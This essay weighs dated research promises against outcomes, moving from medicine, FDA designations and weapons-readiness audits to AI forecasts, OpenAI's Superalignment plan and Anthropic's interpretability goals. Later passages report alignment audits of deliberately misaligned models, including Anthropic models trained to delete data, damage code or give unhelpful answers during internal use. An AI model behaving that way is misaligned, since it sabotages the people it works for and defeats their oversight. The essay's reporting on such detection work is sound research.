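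Most of the losses came before anyone ran a randomised trial. Of the 27 ideas that reached one, 19 had at least one favourable result. So the typical idea never got a serious test, rather than being refuted in public. Some of the 74 without a trial may have failed in early, unpublished studies, since researchers often don't report disappointing results.

A longer follow-up would probably not have found many more successes. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that an idea with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. This supports Funk's horizon of 10 to 15 years.

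The best predictor of progress was a company's involvement in the original research. Ideas moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast (interval 3 to 19) when an author worked in industry. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suggests that companies mostly develop work they have been part of from the beginning. Companies may also have chosen better ideas to begin with. The data can't separate these explanations, but the signal was useful either way because a funder could have read the authors' affiliations on the day of publication.

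Ioannidis is also reluctant to blame only the people who were supposed to turn discoveries into treatments. He argues that the basic science may have been immature, because researchers in the 1980s often studied one or a few biological pathways, while common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes.

Even the ideas that moved forward were not always those with the strongest laboratory results. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a review of 1,026 agents that researchers had tested against stroke in animals. Those that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in the animals about as much as those that did not.

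### The wait for treatments that became famous

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues studied how long well-known treatments had taken to develop. Science-Based Medicine, a site run by doctors and scientists, quotes their results. They selected treatments claimed to be effective in at least one study from 1990 to 2004 that had been cited at least 1,000 times, then looked for the first publication or patent describing each treatment. The median gap between that first description and the earliest highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years.

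The 24-year figure covers only treatments that became famous, so it doesn't show how many discoveries fail. The claimed benefits of some of these treatments later shrank or disappeared, and those treatments had a median gap of 44 years, compared with 17 years for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported that it had implausibly large effects on survival. Ioannidis and his colleagues concluded that claims of large benefits from old treatments need extra caution.

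The citation rule left only 32 treatments. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog, objects that the rule excluded bone marrow transplants, important antibody drugs for cancer and every gene test. The rule probably favoured treatments for common diseases, which attract the most citations.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, found 23 papers that estimated such delays but could compare few of them, because researchers had measured between different start and end points. They considered the figures of limited use to people who manage research. A funder should be at least as careful about applying them to a different field.

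### "Breakthrough" in the press and at the regulator

To study how journalists describe cancer drugs, Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad searched Google News for "cancer drug" together with any of ten superlatives, including "breakthrough", "miracle" and "game changer". *Glowing terms often used for new cancer drugs in health news* (Seaman, 2015) reports that they found 94 stories from five days. According to the medical news site the limbic, the stories came from 66 outlets and contained 97 superlatives describing 36 drugs.

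Half of the 36 drugs had no approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any use. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that five had never been tried in people, and that the stories about them relied on laboratory work, such as studies in mice. Abola and Prasad did not follow the drugs afterwards, so their study can't supply a success rate. They showed that journalists use the same words for a drug on sale and for one that has only worked in mice, so a reader learns very little from the word "breakthrough" about how far a drug has been developed.

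Prasad told CancerNetwork that small biotech companies, industry experts and physicians had all contributed, along with journalists, and that people at each stage of a drug's development probably have a reason to embellish.

Since 2012, the FDA has been able to designate a drug as a "breakthrough therapy" if it treats a serious condition and early evidence from patients suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Companies apply for the designation, and FDA staff have granted roughly four in ten requests, so the label excludes many drugs whose makers thought they deserved it.

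Hwang and colleagues (Journal of Clinical Oncology, 2018) compared designated and undesignated drugs among the 58 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2017. The 25 designated drugs took a median of 5.2 years to reach their first approval, compared with 7.1 years for the others. The designated drugs also delayed tumour growth for longer (a median of 8.6 months, compared with 4.0), but with so few drugs the difference could have been due to chance. The share of patients whose solid tumours shrank was about the same in both groups.

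The designation therefore predicted speed better than benefit. It also caused some of that speed, because the FDA gives designated drugs more advice and attention. The comparison included only approved drugs, so it can't show whether designated drugs are more likely to be approved.

### Weapons programmes that began with unready technology

Engineers can rate a technology on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale before most of the spending begins, and auditors can later check whether the rating mattered. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has done this for weapons programmes for more than two decades. It counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has been proven in its intended setting, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in orbit is difficult. In the 2000s, Pentagon policy required only level 6.

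GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covers 52 programmes, and GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covers 62. The table shows how much research and development costs grew beyond the first full estimate, both for programmes whose critical technologies all met the standard when development began and for programmes where some did not.

| Audit and standard | Programmes that met it | Cost growth if met | Cost growth if not met |
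|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, level 7 | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| 2006, level 6 | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |
| 2007, level 7 | 16% | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| 2007, level 6 | 32% | 8.4% | Not reported |

Delays followed the same pattern. In the 2007 audit, programmes that began with mature technology ran less than a month late on average, while the others ran more than 20 months late. The 27 programmes with full data were originally scheduled to take 99 months on average.

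A successful test in a simulated setting (level 6) was much weaker evidence of maturity than a successful test in the field (level 7). In 2006, programmes that met the Pentagon's standard, level 6 or higher, had cost growth of 18.8 percent. That group included the level 7 programmes, which had much lower cost growth, so growth must have been above 18.8 percent for those that had stopped at level 6.

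These averages rest on few cases. Ten percent of 52 is about five programmes, and many programmes appear in both audits, so the 2007 figures are not independent confirmation. The ratings may also be inaccurate, because GAO asked programme officials to rate their own technology, in most cases did not check their answers, and could not always reconstruct how ready a technology had been years earlier. Officials on a troubled programme may have remembered its technology as less ready than it had seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the gap. But officials also had a motive to overstate readiness, since their careers depended mainly on keeping the programme funded, and this would understate the gap.

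A later audit casts some doubt on how much technology maturity explains by itself. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) looked for practices with a statistically significant link to cost or schedule among 21 programmes. It found three: an early review of the whole design, finishing at least 90 percent of the drawings before a later review, and testing a complete prototype by that same review. Starting with mature technology was not one of them. Programmes that tested a complete prototype in time had schedule growth of 13.3 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the others. With only 21 programmes, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of mature technology, but testing parts separately may also be a poor guide to whether they will work together.

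The Pentagon still starts programmes with unready technology. Since 2018 it has used a fast track for prototypes and equipment that should be finished within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, some of it at readiness level 3 or 4. The technology remained immature in seven of the eight programmes still under way. Another 11 programmes had not identified any critical technologies when they began, so nobody could rate their maturity. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies for one of these, the XM30 combat vehicle, and several turned out to be immature.

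By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. This is only one example, and a new version of an existing aircraft is easier to develop than most projects. But the fast-track label is a poor guide to speed, since Pentagon policy does not clearly require programs to have mature technology when they enter. GAO recommended such a requirement in July 2026, and the Pentagon agreed.

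### Readiness and delay in spacecraft

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured the delay at each level of readiness, using 28 NASA programmes. They defined slippage as follows:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) ÷ first estimate

A project planned for four years that took five slipped by 25 percent. Each programme's readiness is the average readiness of its components, with more weight given to the expensive ones, rounded down. The right-hand column below applies the average slippage to a four-year plan.

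| Readiness level at the start | Average slippage | A four-year plan would take |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 7.1 years |
| 5 | 57% | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 years |
| 7 | 19% | 4.8 years |
| 8 | 7% | 4.3 years |

The largest improvement came between levels 5 and 6, the point at which engineers move from testing components to testing a prototype. Dubos and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the averages, in which each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43 percent:

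average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

They then worked out how much spare time a manager should add. At level 6, the curve gives an average slippage of 29 percent. Slippages at that level range from almost zero to about 67 percent, and they took a quarter of this range, or 17 percentage points, as the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If slippage follows a bell curve, it has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the average by more than 0.84 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the manager would therefore need to add 29 + 0.84 × 17, or about 43 percent. The same calculation at level 4 gives a margin of about 130 percent, which would extend a four-year plan to more than nine years.

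These figures are less precise than they look. There were only about six programmes at each level, and Dubos and colleagues assumed the bell curve for illustration because they had too little data to find the true shape. At every level, even level 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. The averages may also be too optimistic, because slippage can't be calculated for cancelled programmes, which have no final duration. The general pattern is still believable, since it matches what GAO found for different projects at a different agency.

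### What makes a label informative

The labels in these studies differ greatly in what it took to earn them.

| Label | Entry test | Who applied it | What later happened or was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in a leading journal | The journal's ordinary review | The researchers themselves | 5 of 101 licensed after about 20 years |
| Superlative in the press | None | Journalists and the people they quoted | 18 of 36 drugs had no approval |
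| Breakthrough therapy | Early evidence in patients of a substantial improvement | The regulator | Approval about two years sooner, with no proven extra benefit |
| Mature at the start of a weapons programme | A prototype that had worked in its intended setting | Programme officials, mostly unchecked | Cost growth of 2.6%, against 32.3% for the rest |

A strict entry test seems to matter most. The maturity rating was informative even though officials mostly rated their own work, probably because it depended on a specific event, such as a prototype working on an aircraft, while almost any result can be called promising. Relaxing the test by one level made the rating much less informative.

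The case for an independent judge is mostly indirect, because none of these studies compared the same label with and without outside checking. But FDA staff turned down more than half of the companies that asked for the breakthrough designation, which suggests that many more drugs would carry it if companies could award it to themselves.

Claims of promise can be tested and judged more effectively when they name a specific use. The FDA designates a drug for a particular condition and compares it with the treatments patients already have, so the designation includes a baseline. Engineers likewise can't say that a prototype has worked in its intended setting until someone has decided what that setting is. Naming a use doesn't guarantee a usable product, though. All 101 journal articles promised treatment or prevention, and 96 had produced no licensed product two decades later.

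MIT Technology Review's award to mechanistic interpretability has an advantage over a company's announcement because the judges came from outside the laboratories. But the magazine published no test that a technique had to pass and named no specific task for the technique, so the award is closer to high praise in the press than to a readiness rating.

### Delays that software avoids and delays it shares

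An AI safety technique can avoid some of the slowest steps in medicine and weapons development. Doctors must recruit patients and wait to see whether they recover, and weapons makers must build factories and finish thousands of drawings. A researcher with access to a model can often re-test a linear probe within days, and a developer can add one to a product without manufacturing anything. The 24 years that famous treatments took is therefore a poor guide to how long a safety technique will need.

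Easy testing should also raise the success rate, because most of the medical promises stalled before a randomised trial. Of the 27 ideas that reached one, 5 led to a licensed treatment. That is 19 percent, with an interval of 8 to 37 percent, and nearly four times the rate for the whole cohort. But 19 percent is too hopeful an estimate for safety techniques, even if they are easy to test, because somebody had judged those 27 ideas worth the cost of a trial. If trials had been almost free, many weaker ideas would have been tested too.

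Some causes of delay are not specific to patients or factories and could also affect AI safety techniques. Medical ideas moved faster when a company had been involved from the start. A safety technique from a university may be similarly delayed, since only the developer of a commercial model can build the technique into it. Software development can also cause delays, and 26 weapons programmes named it as a risk in GAO's 2020 audit.

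Weak early evidence is as much a problem in software research as in medicine. Ioannidis recalls that Nature announced a gene for osteoporosis on its cover in 1994. A study of a few hundred people had found that the gene explained 75 percent of the genetic variation in bone density, but a later study about 100 times as large found that it explained less than 1 percent.

Ioannidis also shows why so many positive results from small studies are false. Suppose researchers test 110 ideas, 10 of which are right, in studies so small that they detect a real effect only 20 percent of the time. They will confirm 2 of the 10 right ideas. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, 5 of the 100 wrong ideas will also appear to work. Only 2 of the 7 positive results, or 29 percent, are correct, even if every researcher is honest and careful. The same arithmetic applies to a safety technique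 that its inventors have tried on a handful of models or prompts. Faster experiments help only if researchers use the time saved to run larger tests and repeat them.

Quick tests also don't make discoveries arrive on time. GAO's auditors wrote in 2006 that successful companies know "invention cannot be scheduled" and keep the search for new technology separate from the development of products with a delivery date. A laboratory can reasonably promise to run a finished method on its next model by the spring. But if the method still depends on an unsolved problem, quick tests will save time only after that problem is solved.

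## Dated predictions compared with what happened

A few researchers have scored large collections of dated predictions after their dates passed. One collection is a 1967 list by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

### Forecasts of technology in general

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred technology forecasts. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. More than 55 percent of the predicted innovations had not appeared by the end of the twentieth century.

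Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including defence, materials and aerospace. The panel judged about 80 percent of those in computers and communication correct, but no more than about 50 percent in any other field. If "very likely" means a chance of 80 percent or more, the results justified Kahn and Wiener's use of the phrase in only one field.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already becoming cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. Like Funk, who gives forecasters similar advice, Albright drew this explanation from the cases it explains.

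In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, though the researchers could not explain why from their data.

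Forecasts based on consulting experts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. For example, MIT Technology Review's editors and their academic advisers were right about natural-language processing in 2001 but wrong by more than a decade about its timing. When a respected researcher promises that a technique will work by a certain year, a funder has more reason to believe that it will eventually work than that it will work by then.

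Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology about as often as they underestimated it. This conflicts with the common belief that technology always arrives late, although the breakthrough lists, weapons programmes and spacecraft all seem to support that belief.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how people count. Suppose forecasters give dates for 100 inventions, and 30 arrive early, 30 arrive late and 40 never arrive. A researcher can calculate a timing error only for the 60 that arrived, and will find early and late arrivals equally common. A funder who checks each invention on its due date will find only 30 of the 100, and will conclude that technology is usually late. Both counts are correct, but the funder's is the right one for judging a promise with a deadline, because it includes the inventions that never arrived.

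The rest may come from who chose the dates. Weapons and spacecraft managers were estimating their own projects, and a short schedule helps a project win approval. Outside forecasters don't have that reason to be optimistic. Technologies that arrive earlier than predicted are also easy to overlook, because few people go back to an old forecast once the technology is in use.

### Forecasts of AI

Predictions about AI have long had a reputation for missing their dates. In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that past hype about AI is a reason to doubt current forecasts. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how bad it was even then. Predictions since then have a better record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey, conducted six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI researchers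 estimated dates for 32 milestones. It judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). He included his own forecasts, most of them made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

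| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
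| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two programming and maths forecasts were more optimistic than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points. On a steady trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can climb quickly.

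Company leaders made the opposite error, predicting progress slightly too early. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, so a reader who dismissed their predictions as salesmanship would have been misled. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The six underestimates Todd cites may amount to one or two separate mistakes, because better models raise maths scores, programming scores and revenue together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller underestimates in a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

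AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports mixed results for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the group published in April 2025. The group expected a score of 88 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 81 percent. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error. Whether progress was ahead of or behind the forecast therefore depends on which version is used.

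Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves, whether they expect more progress or less. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

### Whether safety research keeps pace with AI

A funder could use these records either to trust or to doubt a promise that a safety technique will work in three years. The promise might even be too cautious if safety research moves at the pace of AI, but it deserves as much doubt as similar promises in medicine and engineering if the research moves at the pace of other sciences.

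One forecasting contest allows a direct comparison on a small scale. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted how well AI would do a year later on four benchmarks. Only one of the four had much to do with safety. It measured robustness, the ability to classify images correctly after someone has subtly altered them to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Predicted score | Actual score |
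|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The robustness benchmark was the only one on which progress was slower than forecasters expected. The shortfall was less than four points, and one benchmark over one year can't establish a general rule. The benchmark also tested image classification, which has little in common with the safety of a modern chatbot.

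A later review, *AI in 2025*, similarly judges that the models' own resistance to deliberate attacks was "not improving much", and credits the practical gains to separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Users may therefore have become safer without much progress on making the models themselves resistant, just as solar power spread through cheaper ordinary panels rather than the new technologies that *Scientific American* had listed.

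Forecasting safety progress is also harder because there are few agreed measures of it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. They argue that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods, and propose judging findings by whether they help people make concrete decisions. Without a measure recorded every year, forecasters have no trend to extend and must rely on expert opinion, which Fye and colleagues found less reliable for predicting dates.

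The one field where Albright found that forecasts succeeded had long-running trends in capability and cost. AI capability has similar trends in computing power and benchmark scores, but most safety techniques don't. This is a reason to be wary of using Todd's results to predict a shorter wait for a safety technique, but it doesn't prove that the wait will be long.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI made the best-known dated promise about AI safety on July 5, 2023, when it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people, and alignment means making it follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team.

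The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. To make the first system trustworthy, the team would need a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to judge, a way to check it for bad behaviour, and a trial of the whole process. In that trial, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

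OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. In a footnote, it defined success as providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Few declarations name both a deadline and an outside judge. But OpenAI did not specify a test, and a community that disagrees about how hard the problem is may also disagree about whether someone has solved it.

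In episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) asked Leike about interim milestones. By mid-2025, Leike wanted the team to have a set of techniques it would trust to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering work remaining. The automated researcher should be mostly finished by mid-2026. He said that humans would ideally hand over at least 99 percent of alignment research tasks. The team would then have until mid-2027 to solve the full problem.

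Leike allowed for a delay if AI progressed slowly, because the automated researcher needed a capable model and GPT-4 had not been very useful. Slow progress would also make the problem less urgent. Filan also asked what would happen if the models were good enough but the safety research was not. Leike answered, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal."

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved it, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

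The most concrete part of the promise was computing power. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as calling this the largest investment in alignment ever made. After the team disbanded, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

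The deadline is still seven months away, so it is too early to call the goal a failure, but the dates for the intermediate targets have passed. In April 2025, shortly before the first was due, Amodei still thought reliable methods for diagnosing advanced models were probably five to ten years off. AI systems can now do parts of alignment research, as when Claude improved an SAE overnight in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, but people have not handed over close to 99 percent of the work. As of December 2026, no laboratory had convinced the field that it had solved superintelligence alignment.

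The technical forecast may have been reasonable in 2023, but the organisation failed first, and a forecaster who considered only the research would have missed that risk. For example, if a company has a 20 percent chance each year of closing a research team or depriving it of resources, the team has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of lasting four years. If it then has a 50 percent chance of solving its problem, the overall chance of success is about 20 percent. These figures are invented, but the same multiplication applies to any promise that depends on one team keeping its budget.

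### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic was aiming for something narrower, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the deadline is either within four weeks or just over a year away.

In the same essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan. The 2027 goal of detecting most problems is a lower standard, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But readers who remember only "2027" will mistake the company's goal for its chief executive's forecast.

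Both laboratories set their dates at least partly by when they would need the technique. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he did not want to deploy it without better interpretability. Leike told Filan that four years was short enough for the results to be useful even if AI advanced very fast. Such a need can attract money and staff, which may speed up the work, but it is weak evidence of how long the research will take.

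Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3 percent at most. Researchers may not need a full catalogue to detect most problems, but they would need to know which features matter.

The goal's wording is harder to check than its date. Without a complete list of a model's problems, nobody can measure what share of them a tool has found. Researchers get around this by planting a problem and asking others to find it. Amodei describes one such exercise, in which three of four teams found a flaw that colleagues had put into a model. Some teams made good use of interpretability, but the teams also studied the model's behaviour and training data, so their success doesn't show how well interpretability would have worked by itself.

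Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. According to ClawdBytes' *We can now read what Claude is thinking kind of* (2026), the company gave them to an AI auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. The auditor found the cause 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without the tool, but it still failed in most attempts. The tool also sometimes invented details of conversations, so its users had to treat its output as a hypothesis.

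These percentages come from attempts on one difficult model, so they don't show what share of all problems Anthropic can detect. Most problems in released models may be easier to find than one planted on purpose. But "reliably" ought to include the hard cases, because Amodei most wants to catch models that hide their aims.

In 2026, Anthropic was still studying whether its alignment audits would expose a model trying to sabotage the company. Its researchers trained three models to delete data, damage code or give unhelpful answers during internal use, but did not train them to hide what they were doing, so this was an early test on relatively easy cases. Anthropic seems unlikely to reach its aim by the beginning of 2027. Whether it will do so by the end of 2027 is harder to predict, given how fast AI has been improving.

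### Casper's ten predictions

Casper's predictions for Anthropic's May 2024 SAE paper covered much smaller steps. He wanted to know whether the paper would make SAEs a useful tool, beyond being an interesting way of looking at models. The table paraphrases his predictions and lists the probability he assigned to each, along with the result according to *EIS XIII*.

| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
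|---|---|---|
| Show that features look coherent to people | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's output by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task on chosen examples | 80% | Yes |
| Retrain the model through its SAE better than standard methods can | 20% | No |
| Show that running a model through its SAE removes unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
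| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect abnormal inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No |
| Make the model sturdier by training it against disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model's behaviour | 5% | No |

The probabilities add up to 3.74, so Casper's score of −0.74 for the paper was a shortfall of less than one item. Splitting the list shows where it came from:

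first three: 3 − 2.74 = +0.26

other seven: 0 − 1.00 = −1.00

Casper had expected one success among the seven harder items, and the paper achieved none, which was unsurprising by his own estimates. If the seven were independent, the chance of no successes was 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 33 percent. Success on one item would probably have made success on others more likely, which would raise the chance of no successes.

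The score also measures the paper rather than Casper's forecasting, which was accurate. Everything he thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else did. His ten predictions have a Brier score of 0.022. This common test of forecasts averages the squared gap between each probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

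Casper's main criticism, that the paper had not shown SAEs to be competitive with existing methods, doesn't depend on the −0.74 figure. The three things the paper did all had precedents in earlier research, and it did none of the seven that would have been new. Those seven also mix different kinds of progress. Casper noted, for example, that retraining through an SAE would not count as interpretability.

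He then concluded, more harshly, that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability programme better than practical safety work did. By that he meant research that mainly earns a company credit with the press and government. A list of results can't show a company's motives, and the paper would have looked much the same if Anthropic had simply thought basic science should come first.

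Several people who replied defended the paper on those grounds. One argued that it was important to know whether the method would still work on large models, since some researchers might have expected it to fail. The commenter added that only a company like Anthropic had the models to run that experiment, while outsiders could try out practical uses afterwards. The same commenter said Casper's view would become more convincing if Anthropic did not make significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was.

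Another reply compared the paper to a profitable company whose shares fall because investors had expected more. The paper could be valuable and still disappoint, and Casper had called its experiments brilliant. Other commenters were more critical, and one thought the paper did not deserve the attention it got, partly because the researchers had not checked whether turning down a feature for flattery would improve a model's score on an existing flattery test.

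Two months later, Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, listed the next five hurdles in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). This is evidence that the team was not hiding how much work remained, although far fewer people read such updates than read about the Golden Gate Bridge example.

In October 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time every item required SAEs to compete with an existing method, and he said his probabilities would have been much higher without that condition. They added up to 1.65, which means he expected fewer than two of the eight to come true. He raised the probability of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data from 25 percent in May to 60 percent. The later experiments, in which SAEs often lost to simpler methods, suggest that 60 percent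 was too optimistic.

A researcher at Google DeepMind objected that the number of successes in "the next paper" would depend on how the team divided up its work, since a team with one good result might publish it immediately rather than waiting for more. The researcher recommended giving a date instead. Casper stood by the total of 1.65 but called the objection a good point, and promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

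### The market on eight of the ten

A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had already set a deadline for the original list, asking whether at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs would happen by May 26, 2025. Any laboratory's work could count if it used a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet and the results were public.

At one point, the market price implied a 16 percent chance. After the deadline, the market's creator presumed that the answer was no, gave traders a few days to argue otherwise, and closed it as "no" on June 2. Only 18 people had traded, so the price was at best a rough guide to informed opinion.

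The market was a poor test of whether SAEs were becoming useful because its threshold was too high. Three of the ten items had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the seven harder ones. Using Casper's probabilities for a single paper, and again treating the items as independent, the chance of five or more was below one in a thousand. A full year of work by several laboratories would raise that chance, but probably not to near 16 percent. A "no" was therefore likely, and the market would resolve that way whether researchers had achieved none of the seven or four of them.

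A lower threshold would have been more informative, because either outcome would have given a funder evidence about the tool. For example, the market could have been on whether anyone would use an SAE to remove one harmful behaviour, chosen in advance by an outsider, from a leading model at least as well as ordinary retraining did.

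## Experiments that re-tested interpretability methods

Casper's main complaint about Anthropic's May 2024 paper was that it had not compared SAEs with existing methods. Several teams made such comparisons over the following year, and the results led Google DeepMind to change its research priorities.

Interpretability methods need re-testing more than most techniques because nobody has a correct list of what a network represents, and a false explanation can look as convincing as a true one. Researchers test these methods by damaging the network to see whether the explanation changes, or by applying a method to a task with known answers and comparing its results with those of a method that uses less compute.

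### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant from 2014, gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values at each step back through the network.

People often judged saliency maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them more rigorously by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. A network with random parameters can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

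"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence a neural network's output. The researchers first randomised the network's weights. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and trained a network to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, even though the network hadn't learned to recognise digits.

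Guided backpropagation appears to mostly trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that finds the borders of objects without a trained network. People probably accepted the outlines as the network's reasons because a bird's outline looks like a sensible reason to call something a bird.

Judging by eye also misled people about a third method, integrated gradients. The bird stayed visible in its maps after many layers had been randomized, even though the pattern of positive and negative values lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized.

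Other researchers re-tested the 2018 result in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) and argued that it depended on the images. They built pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a network to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The 2018 result is therefore still a reason not to trust a plausible map of an ordinary photograph, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation always ignores the network.

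### Finding what a model knows without labels

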